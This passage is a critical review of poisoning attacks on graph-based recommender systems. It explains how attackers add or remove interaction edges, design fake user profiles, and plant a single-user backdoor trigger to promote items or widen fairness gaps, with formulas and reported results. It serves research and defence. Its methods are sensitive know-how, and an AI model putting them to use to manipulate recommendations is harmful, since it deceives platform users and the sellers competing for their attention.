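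With 12 edges, the gradient method reached 117.6 users, 7.5 times as many as the best simple rule. That is still only 0.39% of all 29,858 users, against 0.05% for the simple rule. The top-50 lists have about 1.5 million places in total, or 36 per item, so the attack gave an item that almost nobody saw about three times the average exposure. On Yelp2018, the attack reached 140.8 users, or 0.44%, with 25 edges.

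With similar budgets, items of median popularity reached more users than items at the 10th percentile. On Gowalla, 7 edges reached 41.4 users for an item at the 10th percentile, while 8 edges reached 87.7 for one at the median. On Yelp2018, 17 edges reached 60.6 users for an item at the 10th percentile, while 16 reached 75.0 for one at the median. The overall counts fall from the 10th percentile to the median, but so do the budgets, so this drop doesn't show that obscure items are easier to promote. A new edge changes an obscure item's scores more, but a better-known item probably starts closer to users' recommendation lists.

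### Why retraining narrows the gap

With 7 edges, the gradient method reached 59 times as many users as random choice in the fixed model, but only 2.7 times as many after retraining. Retraining lowered the share of all users reached by the gradient method from 0.14% to 0.08% and raised the share reached by random choice from 0.002% to 0.03%. The figure of 117.6 users reached with 12 edges comes from the fixed model, and retraining would probably lower it too.

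Retraining replaces the lookup table the attacker chose the edges for. It also uses every new edge as a positive example, which helps even a seller who picks customers at random. The mask may weaken the chosen edges further because it concentrates on users who have a high score for t but haven't interacted with it. BPR training lowers those scores when it compares t with items those users did choose.

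Retraining also changed the order of the simple rules. With 7 edges, customers with the highest predicted scores for the item did worse than random ones, at 5.2 against 8.8. This is probably because the comparisons their purchases added to training were already nearly right, which left little to correct. A purchase by someone with a low score produces a much larger adjustment.

The gradient method still came first in every retrained test, reaching 1.4 to 4.5 times as many users as the next best rule. Its smallest lead was for median items on Gowalla, where 3 edges reached 20.5 users, against 14.9 for random choice. A seller in that position might reasonably skip the calculation and hand out a few more vouchers. The calculation is more useful for obscure items. With 7 edges after retraining, each voucher reached about three other users, although a place in a user's top-50 list doesn't mean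 they will buy the item.

These figures assume that every chosen customer accepts the offer. They also assume that the seller knows the trained embeddings and everyone's purchases, which few real sellers do.

### Moving one item up one user's list

In *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering*, the attacker wants to raise one item in one user's ranking without connecting the two directly, so the attacker looks for that user's interactions with other items to add or delete. To move a tent up Ben's list, for example, the attacker might add a camping lamp to his history or remove a novel.

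The attacker trains a two-layer LightGCN as a surrogate and then searches greedily. At each step, the program tries every item in the catalogue, adding the edge between the user and that item if it is missing and deleting it if it exists. It keeps the change that helps most and repeats the search on the changed graph until the budget runs out. For a Gowalla user with 34 interactions, the default budget allows 20 changes, which takes about 820,000 trials. The program saves time by updating only the user's embedding. Unlike the single gradient step in the voucher attack, this search accounts for earlier changes when choosing the next one, but it can still miss a better combination of edges.

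To decide which change helps most, the researchers tried two utility functions. Write $z_{ui}=\sigma(\hat y_{ui})$ for the score of item i for user u, and B for the set of items that currently rank above i. Then

$$
T_C=z_{ui},\qquad T_D=z_{ui}-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k\in B}z_{uk}.
$$

The first, C-AUF, uses only the target item's score. The second, D-AUF, subtracts the average score of the items that were ahead of it before the change. Suppose items a and b score 0.90 and 0.80 for Ben, and the target item, a tent, scores 0.60. One change raises the tent to 0.80 but also raises a and b to 0.95 and 0.90, so the tent stays third. Another raises the tent only to 0.70 but lowers a and b to 0.65 and 0.60, so the tent comes first. C-AUF gives the first change a higher value (0.80 against 0.70), while D-AUF gives the second a higher value (0.075 against −0.125).

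The researchers measured success by the deviation rate, or DR:

$$
DR=\frac{\text{new rank}-\text{old rank}}{\max(\text{new rank},\,\text{old rank})}.
$$

An item that moves from 10th place to 2nd has a DR of (2 − 10)/10 = −0.8, so lower values are better for the attacker. An item that moves from 500th to 100th also has a DR of −0.8, although no user is likely to see it in either position. A DR therefore cannot be converted into a hit ratio.

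For each dataset, the researchers drew 60 pairs of a user and an item at random. A third of the items ranked in the user's top 20, a third between 20th and 100th, and a third between 100th and 500th. Every target was therefore fairly promising already. On Gowalla, even 500th place is within the top 1.3% of the catalogue. The average deviation rates with D-AUF were:

| Victim model and attacker's knowledge | LastFM | Gowalla | Yelp2018 |
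|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, trained model known | −0.89 | −0.85 | −0.83 |
| LightGCN, attacked through a surrogate | −0.82 | −0.70 | −0.65 |
| NGCF, attacked through a surrogate | −0.47 | −0.38 | −0.33 |

A DR of −0.70 takes an item from 10th place to 3rd, and one of −0.33 takes it to about 7th. Individual results vary a good deal around the averages. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the DR was at least 0.8 in size. With a surrogate, attacks succeeded for 65% of the pairs on LastFM, a music dataset, but only 23% on Gowalla and 22% on Yelp2018.

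The search did better than the gradient-based alternative they tested, which had surrogate results of −0.76, −0.63 and −0.61 on LightGCN. They attribute this to gradients approximating the objective poorly when an edge can only be present or absent. D-AUF also did better than C-AUF on all three datasets, though only slightly on Yelp2018 with a surrogate (−0.65 against −0.63).

The default budget is large, letting the attacker change up to 60% of the target user's interactions. By comparison, the twelve vouchers in the other study add a single interaction to each of twelve histories. On LastFM, the attack on individual users kept improving as the budget grew and levelled off when the permitted changes reached 80% to 100% of the original number of interactions.

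The researchers also did not retrain the victim model on the changed graph. Their surrogate results give some idea of how much retraining might weaken the attack. In the second row of the table, the surrogate and the victim are both LightGCN, but they have different lookup tables because they were trained from different random starts. That difference alone weakened the average DR on Gowalla from −0.85 to −0.70. Retraining would also replace the lookup table, but the model would learn from the false interactions too, which could help or hurt the attacker. The same paper proposes a defence that reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar users and items.

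### Groups of users who act together

Newer promotion attacks tend to use fake users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) does, as do the earlier attacks it includes for comparison. The 2022 voucher results therefore appear to have no direct successor on newer graph models.

The closest recent work, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), is about real people who coordinate without being paid. Groups of users try to promote or demote films by adding or changing their own ratings. The experiments draw members from clusters of similar users and vary how alike they are, since real groups form in different ways. Success is measured as in the attack research, by the share of users who see the films in their top k. The members do not have access to the model. A fan club or a protest movement can't use gradients to choose its members, so its effect depends on who happens to join.

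Such a group might even help the platform. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a game in which users deliberately interact with an item that the recommender would otherwise suppress. The collective strategies that worked also benefited the platform, under commonly assumed measures of what a platform values. The paper also includes tests on data from the book site GoodReads and a survey of how people try to influence what others are shown. If the result holds in practice, a platform may have little reason to discourage coordinated activity by real users, and it would find it hard to distinguish activity prompted by a seller's vouchers from an enthusiastic campaign.

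### Edge changes that widen the gap between groups

An attacker who wants to embarrass a platform could try to make it serve one group of users worse than another. Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation*, tested how far edge changes can do this. They split users by gender or age and measured the difference in recommendation quality between the two groups. For items, they compared the exposure of the most popular fifth of the catalogue with that of the rest.

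The method gives every candidate edge a trainable number and changes the edge when that number crosses a threshold. After each round, it recalculates the recommendations, measures the gap and adjusts the numbers to widen it, with a penalty for changing many edges. The attacked models were LightGCN, NGCF and an older graph recommender, GCMC.

On the film dataset MovieLens-1M, changes to LightGCN's graph increased the difference in precision between user groups by more than 1,000%. On an insurance dataset, some differences grew by more than 10,000%. Percentage increases can be this large when the original difference was close to zero. The insurance dataset also has only 346 users and 20 items, so changing a few edges can have a large effect.

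Deleting edges widened the gaps more reliably than adding them. The deletions mostly affected the group that already had worse recommendations, which left the model with less data about those users. Additions had mixed effects and sometimes made the system fairer. Differences in item exposure were harder to increase, partly because they were often near their maximum before the attack.

These are close to worst-case results. Boratto and colleagues set no fixed limit on the number of edge changes, and they optimised the attack on the same held-out test interactions they used to measure the gaps. They also kept the models' parameters constant, because retraining at every stage of 108 attacks would have taken too long. A real attacker would have a limited budget, would not know what users will choose next, and would probably face a retrained model.

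Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, came closer to those conditions, but they added fake users instead of changing edges. They added 180 fake users with 160 interactions each to MovieLens, and 60 with 300 each to a Last.fm dataset, which is one fake user for every ten real ones on Last.fm. The table gives the gap between men and women in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, multiplied by 100. The "fairness-aware" version of LightGCN has an extra term in the training loss that penalises unequal treatment.

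| Victim model | Dataset | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | MovieLens | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Fairness-aware LightGCN | MovieLens | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| LightGCN | Last.fm | 2.31 | 2.61 |
| Fairness-aware LightGCN | Last.fm | 0.93 | 2.49 |

The largest change was in the fairness-aware LightGCN, whose F1 score on Last.fm fell from 14.09 to 11.57 for women and from 15.02 to 14.06 for men. The effects on MovieLens were small. Wang and Ge also report that their attack increased the gap in another quality measure by an average of 297% across two ordinary models and two datasets, but most of that average comes from a single gap that grew from 0.20 to 2.21.

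Platforms can use the same kind of edge changes to make recommendations fairer. Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested a method that adds edges to reduce the gap between user groups in *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering*. Across 11 graph models and five datasets, it worked consistently when the model was accurate and the dataset was large. An earlier version, in *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023), had little effect on GCMC and NGCF, mainly because the graph has less influence on their predictions.

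This may also help explain the weaker results on NGCF in the attack on individual users' rankings. The researchers attributed those results to the LightGCN surrogate, which is a poor guide to a different model. But NGCF was also the least sensitive of the three models in the fairness attacks, where the attacker worked on each model directly, without a surrogate.

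## How are fake users designed for a graph recommender?

A seller who can't find enough willing customers can open accounts and pose as customers. The seller then controls each account's whole history instead of single purchases, but has far more to decide. On Gowalla, an account that interacts with the target item and 30 others could have any of about 10¹⁰⁶ histories, so attackers need a way to find good ones without trying them all.

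### Fixed recipes and filler items

The oldest designs follow fixed rules. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) traces them to a 2004 paper by Lam and Riedl and notes that attackers still use them. The rules were written for sites with star ratings. Each fake account gives the target item a high rating and also rates other items, called filler items, to resemble a real user.

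| Recipe | Filler items | Their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Random | chosen at random | drawn from the distribution of all ratings on the site |
| Average | chosen at random | drawn from a distribution around each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | some popular items, the rest at random | the highest rating for the popular items, as in the average recipe for the rest |

If the recommender only records whether an interaction happened, the random and average attacks become the same. In both, the fake user clicks the target item and some random others.

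Filler items also connect the target item to real users. In LightGCN, an account that has interacted only with the target is a dead end, because no path leads through it to anyone else. With a filler item a, there is a path from target t through fake user v and item a to each real user u who has interacted with a. Its weight is

$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_t d_v}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_a}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_a d_u}}=\frac{1}{d_v\,d_a\sqrt{d_t d_u}} .
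$$

A filler item with 1,000 users leads to 100 times as many people as one with 10, but each path has a hundredth of the weight. The total influence is therefore about the same, but spread over more people. The number of filler items also makes little difference once there are a few. An account with n filler items has n routes, each weakened by a factor of n + 1, so going from one filler item to ten raises the total by 82%, but going from ten to a hundred adds only another 9%. The attacker's main choice is which users the paths reach. Retraining works in a similar way, because it pulls the fake user's embedding towards those of the filler items, and the target item's embedding towards the fake user's.

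Filler items can also weaken an attack. Fake interactions promote them as well as the target, and the two compete for places on the same recommendation lists. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) found in *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* that filler items took up a large share of recommendations both before and after an attack. In nine cases in their tests on Douban, a Chinese film site, adding more bandwagon accounts lowered the target's hit ratio. They attribute this to the top ratings that bandwagon accounts give to already popular items.

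### Recommending by random walk

In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), Fang, Gong and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with optimisation. They describe their work as the first systematic study of poisoning against graph recommenders and cite eBay and Huawei's app store as users of such systems at the time.

These recommenders had no embeddings. To rank items for a user, the system follows a random walk on the interaction graph. The walk starts at the user. At each step it jumps back to the user with probability α, the restart probability, and otherwise moves to a neighbouring node, favouring edges with higher ratings. In the long run it spends a fixed share of its steps at each node. These shares, written p_u, satisfy

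$$
p_u=(1-\alpha)\,Q\,p_u+\alpha\,e_u ,
$$

where Q contains the probabilities of moving from node to node, and e_u is 1 at the user and 0 everywhere else. The system recommends the items with the largest shares among those the user has not rated.

Take the small graph of Ana, Ben and Cleo again, with equal ratings and α = 0.3, the value Fang and colleagues used. Cleo has bought only the stove. An attacker who wants to show her the tent adds one fake account:

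| What the fake account rates | Cleo's share for the tent | Cleo's share for the novel |
|---|---|---|
| No fake account | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| The tent | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| The tent and the stove | 5.4% | 2.7% |

Without a filler item, the fake account helps the tent a little, because any walk that reaches the account goes back to the tent. Adding the stove as a filler item also opens a new route from Cleo to the tent. The novel gets fewer visits because some of the walks that used to go from the stove to Ben now go to the fake account.

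### Optimising one account at a time

Finding the best set of fake accounts exactly is computationally intractable. Fang and colleagues therefore build the accounts one by one, adding each to the graph before they plan the next. For each account they replace the hit ratio with a smooth loss. For a user u with recommendation list L_u, it is

$$
l_u=\sum_{i\in L_u} g(p_{ui}-p_{ut}),\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}} ,
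$$

with b = 0.01. Each recommended item adds nearly 1 if it is well ahead of the target, 0.5 if the two are tied, and nearly 0 if it is well behind. The loss therefore roughly counts how many items on the list still beat the target. For Cleo, the novel adds 0.5 before the attack and 0.06 after the fake account has rated both tent and stove.

The loss curve is steepest near a tie. A user for whom the target trails by 0.01 affects the gradient about 30 times as much as one for whom it trails by 0.05. Wang, Liu and Shen's attack on real users' interactions needed a mask to ignore users the attacker couldn't win over, and this loss can do some of that without one. It can only do so if the gaps are large compared with b, because when they are all much smaller than b, the curve is almost straight and all users count about equally.

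Ratings are whole numbers, which rules out gradients, so the method lets them take any value between 0 and the maximum. With w_v for the fake user's ratings and S for the real users who have not rated the target, the attacker solves

$$
\min_{w_v}\;\lVert w_v\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{u\in S}l_u\quad\text{with every rating between 0 and }r_{\max}.
$$

The first term keeps most ratings small, since an account that rates everything would stand out. Projected gradient descent then repeats two moves. It shifts all the ratings a little in the direction that lowers the objective, and it returns any rating that has left the allowed range to the nearest limit. To find the direction, the program needs to know how each rating changes the walk. Differentiating the equation for p_u gives

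$$
\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w_{vi}}=(1-\alpha)\frac{\partial Q}{\partial w_{vi}}\,p_u+(1-\alpha)\,Q\,\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w_{vi}} ,
$$

a system of linear equations that the program solves by iteration. A random walk has no embeddings to retrain, so this gradient captures the whole effect of a rating. The missing retraining term that Tang and colleagues criticised in earlier attacks matters only when the attacker uses the walk as a surrogate for a trained model.

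Finally, the method picks the ten items with the largest values as filler items and discards the values. The fake user gives the target item the top rating and rates each filler item around its real average. The average attack does the same with random filler items, so comparing the two shows how much choosing the items helps.

In the main tests, the attacker knows the algorithm, the restart probability and everyone's ratings. When the attacker guessed the restart probability wrong, the attack was weaker but still did much better than the fixed recipes. Fang and colleagues say an attacker could also plan the attack with only some of the ratings.

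### What "580 times" means

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens 100K, with 943 users and 1,682 films, and on Amazon Instant Video, with 5,073 users and 10,843 items. They averaged the results over ten target items. These are the HR@10 values for unpopular targets, which had at most five ratings:

| Design | MovieLens, 1% fake users | MovieLens, 5% | Amazon, 1% | Amazon, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
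| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 3.17% | 25.00% |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 3.23% | 25.54% |
| Bandwagon | 0 | 0 | 3.14% | 24.81% |
| Optimised | 0.42% | 1.31% | 5.76% | 28.45% |

According to the abstract, a budget of 1% can get an item recommended to 580 times more users. This figure comes from Amazon, where the hit ratio rose from 0.01% to 5.76%. The starting value is equivalent to about half a person and is rounded to one digit, so the true multiple could be quite different. The attack reached about 292 people with 51 fake accounts, which is a large effect, but random fake users reached about 161 and the average recipe about 164. Choosing the filler items therefore multiplied the audience by 1.8, and by only 1.1 when the budget was 5%.

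The test of the bandwagon attack may also have been unfair. In this version, only one of the ten filler items was selected for its high average rating. On a dataset this sparse, an item that averages five stars may have only one rating.

On MovieLens, only the optimised attack reached anybody, and its nine fake accounts reached just four people. An average film there appears in between five and six users' lists, so the promoted film was still less visible than average. With 47 fake accounts, the attack reached only about 12 people.

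The advantage of optimised filler items did not carry over to a different kind of recommender. When the victim used matrix factorisation, fake users at a budget of 1% got randomly chosen Amazon items recommended to 41.4% of users with random filler items and 41.6% with optimised ones.

### Why sparse data help the attacker

Fang and colleagues suggest that sparse data make it easier to create fake users who resemble many real ones. The number of fake users probably matters at least as much. Researchers set this budget as a percentage of users, but its effect depends on how many ratings items normally have. The average item has 59 ratings on MovieLens and 4.5 on Amazon. A 1% budget adds nine ratings to the target on MovieLens, which leaves an unpopular film with at most 14, under a quarter of the average. On Amazon it adds 51, more than eleven times the average, so any sensible recommender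 would treat the item as popular whatever else the fake users had rated.

Sparsity also changed the effect of adding filler items. As each fake account rated more of them, the hit ratio fell on MovieLens but rose and then fluctuated on Amazon. Fang and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. One likely cause is that when a walk reaches an account with n filler items, it has only about a one in n + 1 chance of going to the target next. Once the attacker has used the best filler items, each additional one brings in fewer walks and reduces the share that goes to the target.

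### Concentrating on influential users

A later paper from the same group, *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020), keeps the ranking loss and the account-by-account search, but sums the loss only over the real users whose data most affect predictions for the target item. Its main victim is a matrix factorisation model.

To find these users, the attacker uses the influence function to estimate what would happen if the platform deleted one of their ratings and retrained. For the rating that user k gave to item j, the estimated change in user o's predicted rating of the target is

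$$
\Phi=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\,\nabla_\theta\hat r_{ot}^{\,T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_{kj} ,
$$

where |𝓔| is the number of ratings, ℓ_kj is the training loss on the rating in question and H is as before. The attacker adds up the absolute changes over all users o and all of k's ratings, and keeps the users with the largest totals.

The attacker can know all or only some of the ratings, and the attack still worked without the model's parameters. With 0.5% fake users on Yelp data, it put a random target item in 150 times as many users' recommendation lists as before. Like the figure of 580, this multiple depends on a very small starting value. The paper reports that choosing users in this way also strengthens attacks on graph recommenders.

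### Fake users that anticipate training

With a neural graph recommender such as LightGCN, retraining matters again. Tang and colleagues imitate it on a surrogate, in a method often known as RevAdv. It starts with a table of fake users' interactions and repeats the following loop:

1. Train the surrogate on the real and fake interactions together.
2. Measure how far the trained surrogate is from recommending the target to real users.
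3. Follow the gradient back through the training steps to find how each fake interaction affected the result.
4. Adjust the fake interactions, then set each value to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise.

The loss in the second step is

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_u\ln\frac{e^{\hat y_{ut}}}{\sum_i e^{\hat y_{ui}}} .
$$

It falls when the target's score rises relative to those of all other items. The attacker needs all or part of the interaction data, but no information about the victim model.

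An experiment on artificial data shows how much it helps to follow the gradient through the surrogate's training. There were 900 real and 100 fake users, the surrogate was trained for 100 steps, and the victim was the same type of model. Following the gradient through all 100 steps gave an HR@10 of 56.8%. Following it through only the last five gave 36.8% but used about a twentieth of the memory. However, the full calculation did not give the best result in a test where the surrogate was instead a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each item's list of users. Tang and colleagues suspect that a slightly inaccurate gradient can help the search escape from poor solutions.

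They also attacked a filtered version of Gowalla with 13,100 users, using 131 fake ones. Each test promoted five items together and counted a hit if any of them appeared in a user's top 50. These are the results for a matrix factorisation victim of the same type as the surrogate:

| Popularity of the target items | HR@50 before | HR@50 after |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 10.14% | 14.05% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 3.45% | 5.90% |
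| 50th to 75th percentile | 0.70% | 2.87% |
| Bottom half | 0.05% | 1.83% |

The most popular items gained 3.9 percentage points and the least popular gained 1.8, so by that measure Tang and colleagues are right that unpopular items are harder to promote. But the least popular items had the largest relative increase, about 37-fold compared with 1.4-fold for the most popular. Going from about 7 users to 240 might be worth more to the owner of an obscure item than a gain of around 500 would be to the owner of a bestseller.

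None of the victim models in these tests was a graph neural network. The loop would work with one, and Tang and colleagues' gradient would then include the immediate effect of each fake edge on message passing. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, from 2026, continues this work for attackers who don't know the victim model.

### Generators that learn from real profiles

Other designs train a neural network to produce the fake profiles. GOAT, an attack by Wu and colleagues, uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes fake examples and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones.

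GOAT samples items from a real user's profile so that the fake user has a believable combination of tastes. If the profile has too few suitable items, it adds others, preferably ones that some user has rated together with those already chosen. The number of ratings stays within limits taken from the data (8 to 35 on Douban). The generator then turns random numbers into initial ratings and link strengths between the items, and uses graph convolution to blend each item's rating with those of related items. This smooths out suspicious patterns, such as ratings that are all fives and ones.

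The generator minimises

$$
-D(G(Z))+\psi\,\frac1k\lVert G(Z)-X\rVert^2 ,
$$

where Z is the random input, G(Z) the k ratings it produces, D the discriminator's judgement of how real they look, X the real ratings it should resemble and ψ a weight. Nothing in this formula refers to the target item. GOAT optimises how realistic the ratings look, and adds the target afterwards with a rating of 4. The graph convolution is also part of the attacker's tool and has no connection with the victim's structure. The discriminator's real examples are the items' average ratings, so the results are probably close to those of the average recipe. Much of GOAT's advantage may therefore come from sampling items from real profiles. Against a recommender that ignores rating values, the sampling is all that would remain.

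The attacker needs some users' histories and each item's mean rating, but no knowledge of the model. Wu and colleagues attacked four recommenders, including NGCF and a matrix factorisation model trained with BPR. On Douban, with 2,848 users and one target item that nobody's list contained before the attack, the median HR@10 over ten runs was:

| Design | NGCF, 1% fake users | NGCF, 5% | Matrix factorisation, 5% |
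|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.02% |
| Average | 0.08% | 0.12% | 1.22% |
| Bandwagon | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.65% |
| Influence function | 0 | 2.72% | 39.54% |
| GOAT | 0.04% | 3.09% | 63.55% |

With 142 fake accounts, GOAT reached about 1,810 people through matrix factorisation but only 88 through NGCF, the graph model. With 28 accounts, it reached one person through NGCF and the random recipe reached three, so no design had a meaningful effect on NGCF with so few accounts. The difference between the two recommenders was smaller on Ciao, a product review site, where 5% fake users gave 3.46% with matrix factorisation and 1.47% with NGCF.

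These results seem to conflict with a claim by Mu, Liu and colleagues, in *Trust-GRS*, that neighbourhood aggregation and contrastive learning make graph recommenders more vulnerable to fake profiles. NGCF aggregates neighbours, yet it was the harder target on both sites. However, it is an older model without contrastive learning, and GOAT was not optimised against it. NGCF was also less sensitive than LightGCN to the edge changes that Boratto and colleagues tested, so it may be a poor guide to newer graph recommenders.

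Nguyen Thanh, Quach and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning GNN-based Recommender Systems with Generative Surrogate-based Attacks*, designed a generator specifically for neural graph recommenders. Their attack, GSPAttack, trains a surrogate recommender and generates fake users and their interactions. It has a second aim besides promoting the target, which is to keep recommendations of all other items accurate. Nguyen and colleagues give a general form for objectives of this kind,

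$$
\mathcal E=\alpha\,\mathcal L+\beta\,\mathcal A ,
$$

where 𝓛 is the recommender's ordinary loss, 𝓐 measures how far the attack is from its goal, and α and β set the balance. A platform whose recommendations suddenly got worse might look for the cause, so accuracy helps to hide the attack. To train the surrogate, the attacker needs interaction data. On four datasets, GSPAttack did better than all the attacks its designers compared it with, while the recommendations stayed competitive.

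It is less clear that the attack's objective needs a separate term to preserve recommendation accuracy. Neither Wu and colleagues' attack nor Tang and colleagues' tried to preserve it. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fluctuated around its normal level and sometimes improved, perhaps because the copied tastes gave the model more useful data. Tang and colleagues also saw little change in their test on artificial data.

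### Building a profile one item at a time

An attacker can use reinforcement learning to design fake users through a series of decisions. The attacker trains a policy, a neural network that chooses the next item based on what the fake users have done so far. After each full attack, the attacker measures the result, and training makes the choices that led to good results more likely. This doesn't require a gradient through the recommender, so it can work on a system whose inner workings are hidden.

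Nguyen and colleagues describe several attacks that use reinforcement learning to design fake users. PoisonRec (2020) improves its policy with rewards from the system under attack, and arranges the items in a tree so that the policy doesn't have to compare the whole catalogue at each step. LOKI trains against a simulated recommender instead of the real one. *Adversarial Attacks for Black-Box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-Domain User Profiles* learns which real profiles to copy from another platform or domain, so it doesn't have to invent histories.

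The fairness attack by Wang and Ge is a current example. Its policy has three parts. A two-layer graph network represents each user and item in the current graph, including the fake edges added so far. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order, tracks the items already chosen. An attention layer then assigns a probability to each item the account doesn't already have. An attacker could apply the same method to promotion by rewarding the policy for the target's hit ratio instead of the gap between men and women.

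After a set number of choices, the attacker retrains a surrogate on the real and fake data and measures the gap on held-out interactions. This measurement is the reward. The credit for a choice at step t is the sum of later rewards, with those further away counting for less:

$$
\hat R_t=\sum_{h\ge t}\gamma^{\,h-t}\,r_h .
$$

If γ is 0.99, a reward of 0.30 ten steps later gives the choice a credit of about 0.27. The policy then learns by proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which maximises

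$$
\sum_t\min\bigl(\rho_t\hat R_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat R_t\bigr).
$$

Here ρ_t is the probability of the choice under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose an item with probability 10%. If the choice worked out well, raising that probability increases the objective only up to 12% in the same update. This prevents a few lucky results from changing the policy too much.

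A second policy gives each fake user a gender, since a recommender trained to be fair may use that label. The attack therefore involves more than interactions. The attacker needs the interaction data and the genders of at least some real users, but does not need access to the victim model. The surrogate is a matrix factorisation model with a fairness term.

On MovieLens, the policy had to make 28,800 choices to fill all the fake profiles. The table shows the effect on LightGCN in NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives more credit to items near the top of the list, multiplied by 100:

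| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 6.06 | 5.87 | 0.19 |
| After an adapted version of Tang and colleagues' attack | 6.06 | 5.86 | 0.20 |
| After the reinforcement-learning attack | 5.90 | 5.63 | 0.27 |

The gap grew by 42%, but recommendations became only 4% worse for women and 3% worse for men. The tables don't include the variation across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of such small changes is due to chance.

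Further tests used the Last.fm data and a neural recommender without a graph. The attack was fairly strong even when the attacker could see only 30% of the training data. Adding more fake users didn't always help. The gap was widest with 20, a third of the number in the main experiment. Fake users worked best with about 300 interactions each, which is close to the average for real users in that dataset.

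## Can one or a few fake users be enough?

Most fake-user attacks need at least one fake account for every hundred real users, which adds up to many accounts on a large platform. The voucher attack by Wang and colleagues needs only about a dozen new interactions, but each has to come from a particular real customer. Several newer attacks are designed to work with a few fake accounts, or just one. They target a smaller audience, use a single carefully designed profile, or promote a different item first.

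### Aiming at a smaller audience

A seller of climbing ropes gains little from having them recommended to people who never climb. If the attacker only has to reach climbers, all the fake users can imitate climbers, and their number can depend on the size of that group instead of the whole platform. For a group of 1,000 people on Gowalla, adding 10% would mean 100 fake users, or about 0.3% of all users.

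AutoAttack, which Guo, Bai and Deng designed in 2023, has two steps, described by Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*. It generates vectors for the fake users from those of the target users, then learns which items to connect the fake users to. In tests on four datasets, with fake users equal to 10% of the target group, target items entered the top 10 for 81% to 87% of the target users. A random attack reached only 19% to 27% of them, although it used fake users equal to 20% of all real users, or more than 6,000 accounts on Yelp.

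These percentages cover only users in the target group, whereas a hit ratio usually covers all users. Reaching 87% of a group of 1,000 would give an HR@10 of 2.9% across all Gowalla users. Li and colleagues don't give the size of their target groups, so readers can't convert their results to the usual hit ratio.

### A backdoor that opens for one fake user

Li and colleagues' own attack uses a single fake user. It is a backdoor, a hidden response built into a model during training, and the model behaves normally until a particular input, the trigger, appears. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (2024) had already used a single node as a trigger in link prediction, the task of predicting missing edges in a graph. In Li and colleagues' attack, the trigger is a fake user who interacts with all 20 target items.

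A small neural network, the generator, produces this user's embedding. It takes the average $\bar e$ of the target items' embeddings and computes

$$
e_v=\varphi(\bar e\,W_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2 ,
$$

where φ is a simple nonlinear function and the W and b terms are trainable. The attacker trains the generator and a LightGCN together. Leaving out the penalties on large parameters, the joint loss is

$$
\alpha\sum\ln\bigl(1+e^{\,\hat y_{up}-\hat y_{us}}\bigr)+\beta\sum\ln\bigl(1+e^{\,\hat y_{un}-\hat y_{up}}\bigr)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} .
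$$

Here u is a target user, s a target item, p another item from the pool that the targets come from, and n an item outside that pool. The last part is the ordinary BPR loss. The α part trains the model to rank the target items above similar ones after the fake user has joined. If a target item scores 2.0 for a climber and a rival rope scores 2.5, the pair adds 0.97 to the sum. If the fake user raises the target's score to 3.5, the pair adds 0.31.

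When the α part is used alone, each round of training pushes down the items in the pool that are not targets in that round, so over many rounds the whole pool drifts away from the target users. The platform might then notice that climbers no longer see ropes. The β part counteracts this by keeping items in the pool above unrelated items. On Yelp, the pool's exposure was 11.8% in a normally trained model. With the backdoor in place but no fake user yet, it was 6.3% without the β part and 10.0% with it.

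The main results were:

| | Yelp | Gowalla | Amazon | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target users reached | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Share of their top 10 taken up by target items | 71% | 92% | 87% | 89% |
| Accuracy after normal training | 0.3412 | 0.5322 | 0.2013 | 0.7605 |
| Accuracy with the backdoor, before the fake user joins | 0.3372 | 0.5157 | 0.1854 | 0.7484 |
| Accuracy after the fake user joins | 0.3245 | 0.4997 | 0.1709 | 0.7324 |

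On Gowalla, the target items filled about nine of the ten places in a target user's recommendation list. Li and colleagues report that accuracy falls by no more than 5%, which is correct in percentage points, but accuracy on Amazon fell by 15% relative to its starting value.

The accuracy figures are puzzlingly high. Li and colleagues define accuracy as the number of items in the top 20 that the user interacted with, divided by 20. MovieLens users have about 22 interactions on average, and the test set holds a fifth of them, or about four per user. If only test interactions counted, even a perfect recommender would score at most about 0.22, far below the 0.76 in the table. The figures must therefore include training interactions or measure something else, such as the share of users with at least one hit.

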